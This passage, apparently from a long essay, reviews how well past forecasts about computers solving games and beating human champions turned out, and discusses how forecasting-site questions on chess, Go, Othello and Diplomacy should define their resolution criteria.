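- Grand master: programs beat most human players, in Hsu's wording.
- Amateur.

Allis reprinted the list in his 1994 thesis and explained how to check some of the entries. A program would be at world champion level if its rating was close to the champion's, or if the two played a close match over many games. He treated solving a game as perfection and outwitting people as a simpler task, which makes "solved" the top level of a single scale. Each game appears only once, so the list doesn't include a prediction of when programs would beat the champions of the games predicted to be solved.

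### The 1990 forecasts for 2000

In the table, "unclear" means that no landmark match or rating settles the entry. "Draughts" here means the version played on a 10 × 10 board.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | solved | solved in 1988 | already true |
| Qubic | solved | solved in 1980 | already true |
| Go-moku | solved | solved in 1992 | right |
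| Nine men's morris | solved | solved in 1993 | right |
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | two years late |
| Checkers | over champion | programs stronger than any human by 1996 | right |
| Othello | over champion | program beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 | right |
| Scrabble | over champion | programs stronger than the best humans | right |
| Backgammon | over champion | programs level with the champion | one level too high |
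| Renju | over champion | one version solved in 2000 | depends on the rules |
| Chess | world champion | program beat the champion in 1997 | right |
| Draughts | world champion | best program ranked about 40th in 1994 | unclear |
| Chinese chess | grand master | no decisive result | unclear |
| Bridge | grand master | amateur level at best in 1994 | unclear |
| Go | amateur | amateur | right |

The results for Scrabble and backgammon come from *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), which compared the programs of the time with the best human players. Hsu's copy of the forecast also lists 9 × 9 Go at grand master level, an entry missing from Allis's reprint.

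The list appears most accurate on solving, with four of the five games solved by the deadline, but two of those had already been solved when the forecasts were made. The forecasters knew that Connect Four had been solved two years earlier, but not that Qubic had been solved a decade earlier. Of the three real predictions, two came true within about three years and the third came true two years late.

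Allis solved go-moku himself in August 1992. A forecaster who is working on a problem knows more about it than most people but can also make the forecast come true, so this forecast's success is weak evidence of how well an outsider could have predicted the date.

Even a well-informed forecaster couldn't calculate when awari would be solved, because the date depended on when someone with access to a powerful enough machine would want to solve it. The size of the computation was known years earlier. In 1994 Allis knew that the game had about 10¹² positions and estimated that solving it by listing all of them would take two terabytes of disk space. He expected the solution to be several years away, because nobody considered awari a high priority and the necessary hardware wasn't yet available. Müller reports that the 2002 solution used 144 processors with 72 gigabytes of memory.

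The renju entry is hard to score because it covered two versions of the game. Only the professional version has special opening rules, which make the players' chances nearly equal. Allis wrote in 1994 that he would now put the simpler version under "solved" and the professional one at grand master level, and that the forecast of "over champion" should be regarded as a compromise between the two. Renju was solved in 2000, so the forecast was too low for the simpler version. It may have been too high for the professional one, whose best programs in 1994 played like intermediate to strong club players.

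Allis also came to see the 1990 entry for bridge as somewhat optimistic, and would have preferred a "master" level between amateur and grand master. With only five levels, a small change of opinion could change a game's rating a lot.

The chess entry was more precise than the headlines about Deep Blue. It predicted that programs would equal the champion by 2000, not that they would be clearly stronger. In 2002, five years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, van den Herik was still asking in the ICGA Journal when a chess program would play at a superhuman level. He was one of the 1990 forecasters, and he could count the chess forecast as a success without claiming that programs were already clearly stronger than the champion.

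For Go, Allis added a stricter test, saying that any dan rating for a program in 2000, even an amateur one, would exceed his expectations. Dan grades rank above kyu grades. According to Hsu, programs played at 1 to 4 kyu in 2008 and reached amateur 1 dan in 2010. The forecast was therefore right by a margin of about ten years.

### The forecasts for 2010

In 2000 van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck made a second list of 15 games for their 2002 survey of solved games. They dropped the games that were already solved and added several new ones, including shogi (Japanese chess) and Lines of Action, in which a player tries to bring all their pieces into one connected group.

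| Forecast for 2010 | Games | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | awari, checkers, Othello | awari (2002) and checkers (2007) right; Othello (2023) 13 years late |
| Over champion | chess, Scrabble, backgammon, draughts, Lines of Action | chess and Scrabble right; the others unclear |
| World champion | 9 × 9 Go, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons | unclear, though Chinese chess programs reached a professional grade |
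| Grand master | bridge, shogi | shogi right; bridge unclear |
| Amateur | Go | right |

The chess prediction came true ahead of time, when the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. For shogi, Hsu lists a claim of professional 2-dan strength in 2007 and a win over a woman professional in 2010. That is enough for the predicted level, which only requires beating most players.

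Hsu also graded both lists by colour and called the grades for 2010 a personal opinion. The key to the first list includes a colour for programs that did much better than expected, but the key to the second, made in October 2010, does not. Apparently, Hsu did not think programs for any of the 15 games had done much better than expected.

The forecast for Othello is the clearest mistake on either list, and it reversed an earlier opinion. In 1994 Allis called the chances of solving Othello in the near future "extremely remote" because there were too many positions to list, the tree of possible games was too large to search, and endgame databases wouldn't work for a board that fills up instead of emptying. He thought it could be solved in the coming decades only if someone discovered an unknown structure in the game. Six years later, van den Herik, who had supervised Allis's thesis, and two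 colleagues expected a solution by 2010.

Both forecasts were wrong, although Allis's was closer. Takizawa's solution came 29 years after the thesis and used a strong existing program and an enormous amount of computing, rather than hidden structure of the kind Allis had in mind. In 1994 the best programs could work out the result of a game with about 24 squares still empty. Takizawa's could do so with 36 empty, and a supercomputer let him repeat this for 1.5 billion positions. The obstacles Allis listed were all real, but a combination of methods overcame them.

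The second list's forecast for checkers was more confident than that of Schaeffer's team, which was working on the proof. The ICGA Journal (2004) quotes the team as saying it was "too early to tell" when their forward search would meet the endgame databases. By then the databases held more than 10¹³ positions, and the team finished the proof three years later. The forecast for checkers was right, but the same confidence led to the forecast that Othello would be solved.

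### How much skill the lists showed

Someone who knew nothing about these games could also have done well by predicting in 2000 that none of the 15 would be solved by 2010. That forecast would have been right about 13 of them and wrong about awari and checkers. The published list was right about 14, including chess, shogi, Go and nine others that it listed as remaining unsolved, and was wrong only about Othello.

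The same comparison for 1990 leaves out the two games that were already solved. If renju is counted as solved in 2000, the published list was correct for 11 of the other 13 games, and a forecast of no new solutions would have been correct for 10. Each list therefore beat the forecast of no new solutions by one game.

This comparison is a little harsh. It counts the prediction that Go would remain unsolved the same as the prediction that go-moku and nine men's morris would be solved next, though the second is much more useful. But it shows why a long list of correct predictions can be less impressive than it looks.

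The second survey also predicted how large a game could be solved, and how accurate that forecast was depends on what "solved" means. Scheuring (2010), in *Solved Games (I)*, summarizes the forecast as a rise from 10¹¹ positions to 10¹³ and concludes that researchers had far exceeded it by solving a game with 10²¹ positions, Hsu's figure for checkers. On that reading, the forecast was too low by a factor of 100 million.

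But the figure of 10¹¹ was Allis's limit for listing every position, and the checkers team listed only 39 trillion positions, about four times the forecast of 10¹³. The forecast was rather good for the method it covered.

Some forecasts about solving come with a condition that makes them almost impossible to score. Hsu's slides give an expectation that 8 × 8 Hex was unlikely to be solved without fundamental breakthroughs, then report that researchers solved it in 2009. By Müller's dates, Yang had already solved the centre opening in 2002. The forecast failed quickly unless Yang's way of dividing the board into patterns was a fundamental breakthrough, and nobody had said in advance what would count as one.

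### Predicting a computer chess champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known chess forecast in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing.

Simon and Newell's exception for rules that bar programs from competing could have mattered. Checkers officials later kept Chinook out of the ordinary championship, and chess has never opened its world title to programs. Under such rules, the forecast doesn't apply, however strong or weak the programs are. But in 1968 programs were nowhere near good enough to win the title, so the forecast failed in substance regardless of the rules. Deep Blue's match came 39 years after the article.

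In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet the computer scientist John McCarthy, and later several others, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, then one of the strongest programs, and won 3.5–1.5.

Levy won because of how the bet was worded. It covered a whole match, and he lost the fourth game, so a bet on a single game would have gone against him. The deadline also helped, since another program, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0 in 1989. Levy was also easier to beat than the world champion, so his bet tested a much weaker claim than Simon and Newell's. A forecaster could have expected Levy to lose by 1978 and still have thought the world champion safe for decades.

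Later forecasts by people who followed chess programs closely were better. Allis reports that in 1983 van den Herik expected a program to defeat the world champion before 2000, and one did in 1997. Allis himself was less sure in 1994, three years before it happened. Deep Thought's estimated rating of 2550 would have placed it between 100th and 150th in the world, and Kasparov had won every game against it. Allis thought the champion's defeat seemed inevitable, but that it was unclear whether it would take more than ten years.

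Allis already knew about the plan that worked, Deep Blue, which he described as a project to combine 1,000 Deep Thoughts in one machine. He couldn't tell how much stronger the extra computing power would make it. He suspected that grandmasters understood some patterns whose benefits came too many moves later for a program to find by searching a little deeper.

### Predicting the end of human superiority at Go

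Forecasts about Go mostly erred in the opposite direction. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, *The New York Times* published George Johnson's *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*. It quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, as saying it might be a hundred years, perhaps longer, before a computer beat humans at the game. AlphaGo beat Lee 19 years later.

As an estimate, Hut's forecast was wrong under any reasonable definition of beating humans, because AlphaGo won an even match under normal conditions against one of the best players in the world. Strictly speaking, the forecast can't be false, since Hut said only that it "may" take that long.

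In Alan Levinovitz's 2014 *Wired* article *The Mystery of Go*, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, said it would take perhaps ten years for a program to beat a top professional, though he added that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo did it in two. Its win met any usual standard for a match, so the choice of criterion again doesn't affect how the forecast is judged.

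The estimate was reasonable for the methods Coulom knew. Programs had improved quickly after 2006, when he helped introduce a search that judges moves by playing out many games. By 2014 that progress had slowed, and strong programs still needed a head start of about four stones against professionals. A new method, deep neural networks, later made AlphaGo possible.

A trend line would have done better than either forecast. According to Hsu, a program with an eight-stone head start beat an 8-dan professional in 2008, and Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone head start in 2012. The head start shrank by an average of one stone a year, and at that rate programs would have needed none in 2016.

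The exact match is mostly luck. The line is drawn through two results against different professionals, and redrawing it later would have given the wrong year. For instance, if programs still needed a four-stone handicap in late 2015, they had gained only four stones in seven years, and the new line would have reached zero in 2022.

Some forecasts about Go were right. In 1994 Allis expected people to remain superior for at least ten more years, and possibly much longer. In 2004 van den Herik wrote in the ICGA Journal that programmers' slow progress would continue until at least 2010, and for longer in Go. Neither forecast gave a date by which machines would win, so both were much less likely to be wrong than Coulom's.

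John Tromp, a good amateur Go player, bet the programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. He won the match 4–0 against Many Faces of Go, but lost a rematch 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. Hsu estimated that the best programs rose from amateur 1 dan to 3 dan between 2010 and 2011. A deadline about a year later would probably have reversed the outcome.

### When the wording changes on the way

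A forecast's meaning can also change when someone repeats it. In the March 2004 issue of the ICGA Journal, Yen and colleagues suggested that Chinese chess programs would defeat "a human top player" before 2010. In the introduction to the same issue, van den Herik reported that they expected programs to defeat the human world champion by then.

A win against any leading grandmaster would satisfy the first version but not the second. Hsu puts Chinese chess programs at professional 7-dan level from 2007, which makes the first version plausible. He doesn't mention a match against the world champion. Readers who saw only the introduction would therefore probably score the forecast more harshly than readers of the article.

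Surveys can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same written definition. Katja Grace and colleagues did so in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), which reports the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers. The survey took place in 2016, shortly after AlphaGo's win, so they made the Go milestone harder by asking when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played.

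According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. The condition therefore required a program to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034. Without the condition, the answer would have been zero years. Ataraxos trained on some 160 million games of Stratego, so it would fail a similar test in that game.

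Another of the survey's milestones shows how hard it is to score a result that comes close. It required a program to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. The median forecast was six years. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received information about the game in a form that was easier to use than video, and its ranking doesn't show that it would have beaten the very best players. Whether the milestone was met three years early depends on how strictly its conditions are applied.

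The other milestone, playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, had a median forecast of 3.6 years. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, just before that date. But the main event has thousands of entrants, and luck plays a large enough part that an amateur won it in 2003. Programs had probably met the criterion before the survey if "well enough to win" means having some chance, but perhaps no player will ever meet it if it means being more likely to win than all the other entrants combined.

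### Comparing the errors

The table compares the forecasts whose errors we can measure in years. The first three are deadlines, and the last two are rough estimates.

| Forecast | Made in | Years expected | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone solves awari | 1990 | 10 | 12 |
| Someone solves Othello | 2000 | 10 | 23 |
| A computer becomes chess champion | 1958 | 10 | 39 |
| A computer beats humans at Go | 1997 | 100 or more | 19 |
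| A computer beats the best Go players | 2014 | about 10 | 2 |

The two solutions took 1.2 and 2.3 times as long as forecast, while the milestones in playing strength took anywhere from about a fifth of the forecast time to almost four times as long. The narrower range for solving fits what forecasters could know at the time. They could count a game's positions, estimate the storage needed and see which methods had a chance of solving it, but they had no comparable measurement of how much a new way of choosing moves would improve a program.

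Forecasters also misjudged how well new methods would work, which made some forecasts too early and others too late. Simon and Newell expected chess programs to succeed through heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to avoid examining every possibility. Progress that way was slower than they hoped, and Deep Blue, the program that finally won, relied much more on speed, examining some 200 million positions a second. In Go, searching faster had helped less, and forecasters didn't expect programs to learn good judgment as quickly as AlphaGo did.

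The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who predicted playing strength. The two errors about solving come from short-range lists by specialists, while Hut was an outsider talking to a journalist about a distant future. When the same specialists forecast playing strength in 2000, ten years ahead, they were right about checkers, Othello, Scrabble, chess and Go, and only one level too high for backgammon. The difference in accuracy may have as much to do with who was forecasting, and how far ahead, as with whether they were predicting solving or playing strength.

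The two lists also contain only six real predictions that someone would solve a game, two of them about awari. Four of the six came true by the deadline. Van den Herik worked on both lists, so their errors aren't independent. This is too little evidence to distinguish a forecaster who is right two-thirds of the time from one who is right half the time.

The famous quotations are an even worse sample, because people repeat forecasts that failed in an entertaining way. Accounts of computer games often quote Simon and Newell's forecast of ten years and Hut's of a hundred, while Allis's thesis mentions Van den Herik's correct 1983 forecast only in a clause. The 1990 list, which also records the dull successes, doesn't support the impression from the famous examples that experts know almost nothing about the future of games.

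A forecaster's reputation can depend on which prediction people remember. Levy is known for correctly betting against chess programs. According to Allis, he also predicted in 1989 that existing technology was enough to build a bridge program of world champion strength using brute-force search. Programs have still not beaten the best players at the full game, including bidding.

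## Writing a question that says which event it means

Many past forecasts are hard to score because nobody wrote down in advance what would count. Forecasting websites try to prevent this with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Two such sites, Metaculus and Manifold, have questions about solving games and beating people at them. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one number. Manifold's users bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability.

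### What a conditional question leaves out

Metaculus' *If chess is solved before 2080, must perfect play result in a forced draw?* stood at 80% in January 2025, and its companion, *If chess is solved before 2080, must perfect play result in white winning?*, stood at 20%. Both forecasts apply only if someone solves chess before 2080, so the first could be 80% whether the chance of a solution by then was nine in ten or one in a million. A reader could easily mistake it for a forecast that someone will probably prove chess a draw before 2080.

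To get the chance of an event from a conditional forecast, we multiply the forecast by the chance that the condition comes true. If there is a 10% chance that someone solves chess before 2080, the two forecasts imply an 8% chance of a proven draw, a 2% chance of a proven White win and a 90% chance of no solution.

If nobody solves chess in time, Metaculus will have no answer to score the forecasts against. It annulled an earlier question, which began *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024*, after 87 people had made forecasts. People who expect a question to be annulled have little reason to think hard about their answers.

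Manifold's market *What is the outcome of a traditional game of chess with optimal play?* stays open until someone solves chess, and a separate market covers when that will happen. In August 2025 traders put a draw at 89% and a White win at 11%. The market's rules treat repetition as a draw but leave out the 50-move rule, which could change the outcome under optimal play.

The 80% and the 89% could both be right. If chess is twice as likely to be solved before 2080 when White has a forced win, the odds of 89 to 11 become 89 to 22, which makes a draw 80% likely. There is some reason to expect this difference, because a forced win might have a short proof, as in go-moku, while proving a draw requires a strategy for each side. Manifold traders were more confident of a draw in January 2025, at 96% to 4%. To reconcile those odds with the 80%, chess would have to be six times as likely to be solved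 in time if White has a forced win.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a similar problem with markets on how the economy will do if a given party wins an election. A strong economy might help that party win and also continue afterwards, so the market price doesn't isolate the effect of the party's policies. The Metaculus forecast likewise depends on both the value of chess and how easy each value would be to prove. A question without a deadline suits someone who only wants to know the value, though traders have little incentive to correct a price when they may wait centuries for the result.

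### Asking about the date and the result together

Metaculus' *Atomic Chess solved by 2100?* combines timing and outcome. In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion that also removes the capturing piece and any pieces next to it except pawns. In June 2026 the forecasts were:

| Outcome | Forecast | Share if there is a proof |
|---|---|---|
| White wins | 30.9% | 57% |
| Draw | 21.4% | 39% |
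| Black wins | 2.1% | 4% |
| No proof by 2100 | 45.6% | – |

The first three forecasts add up to 54.4%, which is the chance of a proof by 2100. Dividing each by that total gives the last column. One question therefore gives both the timing and the conditional odds, and the forecasts will all count even if nobody proves anything. Only 14 people had taken part, so the numbers are weak evidence about atomic chess.

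The wording is still ambiguous because the title uses "solved" but the last option is "No Proof by 2100". A strategy-stealing argument would be a proof without being a solution in Allis's sense. Adding an earlier deadline, such as 2050, would show whether forecasters expect a White win to be proved sooner than a draw, which might explain the chess forecasts.

The grade of solution matters even more for Manifold's *Will chess be solved by 2040?*, which stood at 23% in May 2025. If the question requires a strategy, 23% is far too high. Computing power that doubles every two years would be about 360 times as great in 2040 as in 2023, but a proof like the one for Othello would require a search 70 billion times as large as Othello's. A proof without a strategy wouldn't need such a search, but nobody has suggested a promising argument for one. Some traders may have been thinking of an engine that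 never loses, which could exist by 2040 even if nobody could prove that it never loses.

### "Superhuman" at Diplomacy

Some questions are easy to settle because an outside organizer decides the result. In July 2018, for example, Metaculus asked when a self-learning engine such as Leela would become world computer chess champion, and the question resolved in June 2019. The engine only had to win the title, so nobody had to decide how strong it must be.

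Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (2022) has no such organizer. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so a player's result depends heavily on the other six. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in 2022 and scored more than twice their average. That put it in the top 10%, which is not superhuman if "superhuman" means outscoring the best players. A match against one champion wouldn't settle the question either, because the game needs five more players.

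The median forecast kept moving later. In December 2024 it put the event in November 2025, and by November 2025 it put it in June 2027. In December 2024, Metaculus users also gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by the next day. Some had probably not updated old forecasts, and others may have thought that an already published result would count. Either way, the median is a poor guide to when a program will outplay the best people.

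The word "revealed" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a match or to the paper about it. For Ataraxos, the two came more than a year apart.

Other terms for success at Diplomacy are even looser. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a post from the day Meta announced Cicero, states that DeepMind had "solved" the version without negotiation in 2020. A commenter replied that DeepMind didn't seem to claim even human-level play in its paper. The commenter took "solve" to mean superhuman play, which isn't a solution either.

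Manifold's *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players in Diplomacy by 2028?* is much easier to settle because it requires an above-average score over 40 games on a named website. But it sets a lower standard, since about half of all human players would meet it. The question stood at 56% in April 2026.

### Who is playing?

Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess by EOY 2028?* is about whether a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, will beat a grandmaster rated at least 2,700. A chess engine doesn't count. The creator wanted to find out whether a general intelligence could play chess without being built for it, but admitted in March 2023 that the market "grew fast with a unclear description". The creator offered refunds to anyone who felt betrayed by the new rules and kept clarifying them for almost three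 years.

A smaller Manifold market with the same title has different rules:

| Issue | Larger market | Smaller market |
|---|---|---|
| May the model write and run its own engine? | no | no |
| May it consult copies of itself? | yes | yes |
| May software block its illegal moves? | not covered | probably |
| Time limits | any | at least 30 seconds, but not days |
| May the grandmaster see a board? | no, the market is for "blind chess" | yes |
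| What makes it a language model? | recognition by reputable media | it must also understand a human language |

The rule on illegal moves could decide the outcome. A language model can lose track of the position and attempt an illegal move. If a model did this once in 100 moves, it would make at least one illegal move in about a third of its 40-move games. It would lose all of those games if an illegal move meant forfeit, but software that blocked illegal moves would prevent these forfeits. One trader noted that other markets differ on how they treat illegal moves.

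The ban on self-written engines shows how much a clarification can matter. A model that writes good code could probably produce an engine strong enough to beat any grandmaster, but that wouldn't show how well the model itself plays. In December 2025, the creator clarified that such engines wouldn't count. The price fell from 61% in October 2025 to 43% in February 2026. The clarification may explain part of that fall, although the creator had already said so several times, and the deadline was getting closer.

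In both markets, one win against the grandmaster is enough, even if the model is the weaker player. In the larger market, that win can come in a casual online game. A model that won one game in ten would have about a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten games.

Another Manifold market has a similar problem. Its title is about neural networks beating the best human player, but its rules require only a rating above 2,700, which players well below the world champion can reach.

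By comparison, Manifold's *By when will LLM chess bots beat other engines?* requires 99.9% confidence that a language model is stronger than the latest Stockfish. Both programs must use the same hardware and time limits, and at least three people must reproduce the result. If half the games were draws and the model scored 55%, it would need about 470 games to reach that confidence, which is practical for two programs playing fast chess. In July 2025 traders gave a 20% chance that this would happen by 2100.

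### If no human will play

A program can meet a standard without anyone holding the match that would prove it. Several traders doubted that a leading grandmaster would risk losing to a language model in a game played without seeing the board. Magnus Carlsen did play ChatGPT in roughly this way, but one trader argued that he agreed only because he had no chance of losing.

The larger market stood at 42% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks Manifold markets. Leaving lucky wins aside, that could mean a 42% chance that a model becomes strong enough and a certainty that someone will then play it. It could also mean an 84% chance that a model becomes strong enough and a 50% chance that a suitable game then takes place. Someone who wants to know how well language models will play chess can't tell from the price which is right.

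A question writer can deal with this in three ways. The question can resolve "no" if there is no match, but then forecasters also have to predict whether people will be willing to hold one. It can be annulled, which leaves the forecasts unscored. Or it can resolve on a substitute, such as a long series against an engine set to a known grandmaster's strength. The substitute seems best for measuring ability, but the writer has to name it in advance, and an engine weakened on purpose may make different mistakes from a person.

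### What to write down

The examples in the table show how specific each part of a question should be.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules and board | 8 × 8 Othello with the standard starting position |
| Grade of solution | a strategy that secures the game value from the starting position |
| Match result | more than half the points in at least 20 games |
| Opponents | a player in the world's top ten, with no computer help during games |
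| Time and hardware | at most five minutes a move on one desktop computer |
| Verification | a second group confirms the result with its own program |
| Publication | a preprint counts from its posting date if confirmed within two years |
| No match | use a named substitute, or annul the question |

A question needs either a grade of solution or a match result, not both. Every added condition makes "yes" less likely, and a question with too many can resolve "no" even though the event people care about has happened. The blind-chess rule has this fault, because a language model could beat every grandmaster at an ordinary board without satisfying it.

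No set of rules covers every case. Astral Codex Ten describes a market where traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The rules relied on how the media described his clothes, and journalists gradually began to use the word "suit". The people settling the market changed sides several times before deciding on "no". A chess market that lets the media decide what counts as a language model could have the same problem. It is safer to describe the system directly and to name someone who will judge cases the rules don't cover.

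### Two hard cases

Suppose a question had been "Will someone solve Othello by the end of 2023?" If a public claim is enough, Takizawa's 2023 preprint makes the answer "yes". If the question requires independent verification, the published evidence supports "no". If it sets a limit of five minutes a move on one ordinary processor core, the answer is uncertain, because some positions take far longer than average.

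A question that could be settled by any preprint as soon as it appeared would be too lenient, because someone might later find a bug. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar mistake at the market site Kalshi, which settled a bet on how many people watched the Oscars. Kalshi used the first figure in *The New York Times* and kept to it when the newspaper published a higher number the next day.

Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has a better rule. The market dates a solution by when the proof is posted, but it requires most mathematicians to accept the proof and stays open long enough for disputes to appear. A correct solution posted in December 2023 would count for 2023 even if experts took until 2025 to accept it.

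Experts can't read 1.5 billion solved Othello positions, so the question should also specify a computer check. If one position in 1,000 were wrong, a random sample of 3,000 would contain an error 95% of the time. At Edax's average speed, checking those 3,000 positions would take about a day on one core. A separately written program might be much slower, but the check would still take little computation. It tests whether the computation was broadly reliable but wouldn't catch a handful of errors, so there would still be a small chance that the result is wrong.

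The headlines about KataGo in July 2026 raise different problems. Shin's wins make "yes" the literal answer to the question "Will a human beat a leading Go program in 2026?", but they wouldn't count if the question required even games. If it asked when a human would *first* beat such a program, 2026 would be the wrong answer, because Pelrine had done so years earlier.

A question that required games without a handicap could still resolve wrongly if its rules relied on "credible media reports". Someone settling it quickly might read only a headline that leaves out the handicap, as PC Gamer's did. The rules should require game records and match conditions, with news reports only as supporting evidence.

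### Will Go be broken by 2035?

If "broken" means that a program beats one of the best players in an even match, the answer has been "yes" since 2016. The four questions below were still open in October 2026. For each, a preprint or game record counts from the day it becomes public, and the judge has until the end of 2037 to decide whether it meets the rules.

> By 31 December 2035, will someone prove whether Black or White wins from the empty 19 × 19 board, under area scoring and positional superko with 7.5 points of komi? The proof doesn't need to include a strategy. Most specialists who review the proof must accept it, or an established proof-checking program must verify it.

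Faster computers should hardly change this forecast. A general argument that gave the winner on several small boards with komi would be much stronger evidence, particularly if its steps didn't depend on board size. Progress by AI systems on related mathematical problems should count a little. The probability should start very low, but there is no reason to put almost all of it in the last few years before the deadline.

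> By 31 December 2035, will someone find the exact winning margin for Go on an empty 6 × 6 board under area scoring and positional superko, and publish a program that secures it for either side, taking at most five minutes per move on a desktop computer? A second group must confirm the margin with its own program.

A similar question about the full board would almost certainly resolve "no", so a question about a small board is more useful. Kharma and Schintke's results suggest that 6 × 6 would take between eleven weeks and a little over two years on one large machine. A forecaster could reasonably give more than a 50% chance that someone finds the margin. The forecast for the whole question should be lower, because it also requires a practical program and a second group. An announced project with enough memory should raise the forecast considerably, and so should a quick solution of a board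 with 33 or 34 points. If several years pass without anyone trying, the forecast should fall even if computers keep improving, since awari also had to wait for someone to do the work.

> By 31 December 2035, will a program giving three handicap stones win more than half the games in a series of at least ten against a player ranked in the world's top ten? The player must have at least two hours a game, and the program at most one minute a move. If nobody plays such a series, the question is annulled.

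Shin's 2–1 result with two stones counts against "yes", as does his opinion that three would have given him the advantage. Another series at two stones would be the best new evidence, especially if the program had more than 20 seconds a move. A longer match with the same result should lower the forecast, and clear wins for the program should raise it. The annulment rule makes this a conditional question, and as usual with such questions, the condition is correlated with the answer. Top players are more likely to accept three stones if they have started losing with two, so the announcement of a three-stone series would itself be some evidence for "yes".

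> By 31 December 2035, will a Go program that beats top professionals in even games survive a year-long public challenge? At least five teams must enter, and they may study the program's network freely. Each team may use up to a tenth of the computation used to train the program. The program survives if no team's attacker wins more than half of 1,000 even games against it. Colours alternate, and the program may search for up to one minute a move. If nobody holds a challenge, the question is annulled.

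The limit on computation keeps a team from winning simply by training a stronger Go program. The search limit matters because one of the attacks Tseng and colleagues tested nearly always failed once the target program searched for longer.

A new attack that still works when the program searches longer should lower the forecast, and so should any weakness that people can exploit by hand. Attacks that need few resources should lower it more than attacks that need many. If several well-funded teams fail against the same program, the forecast should rise, but a few years without serious attempts should barely change it.
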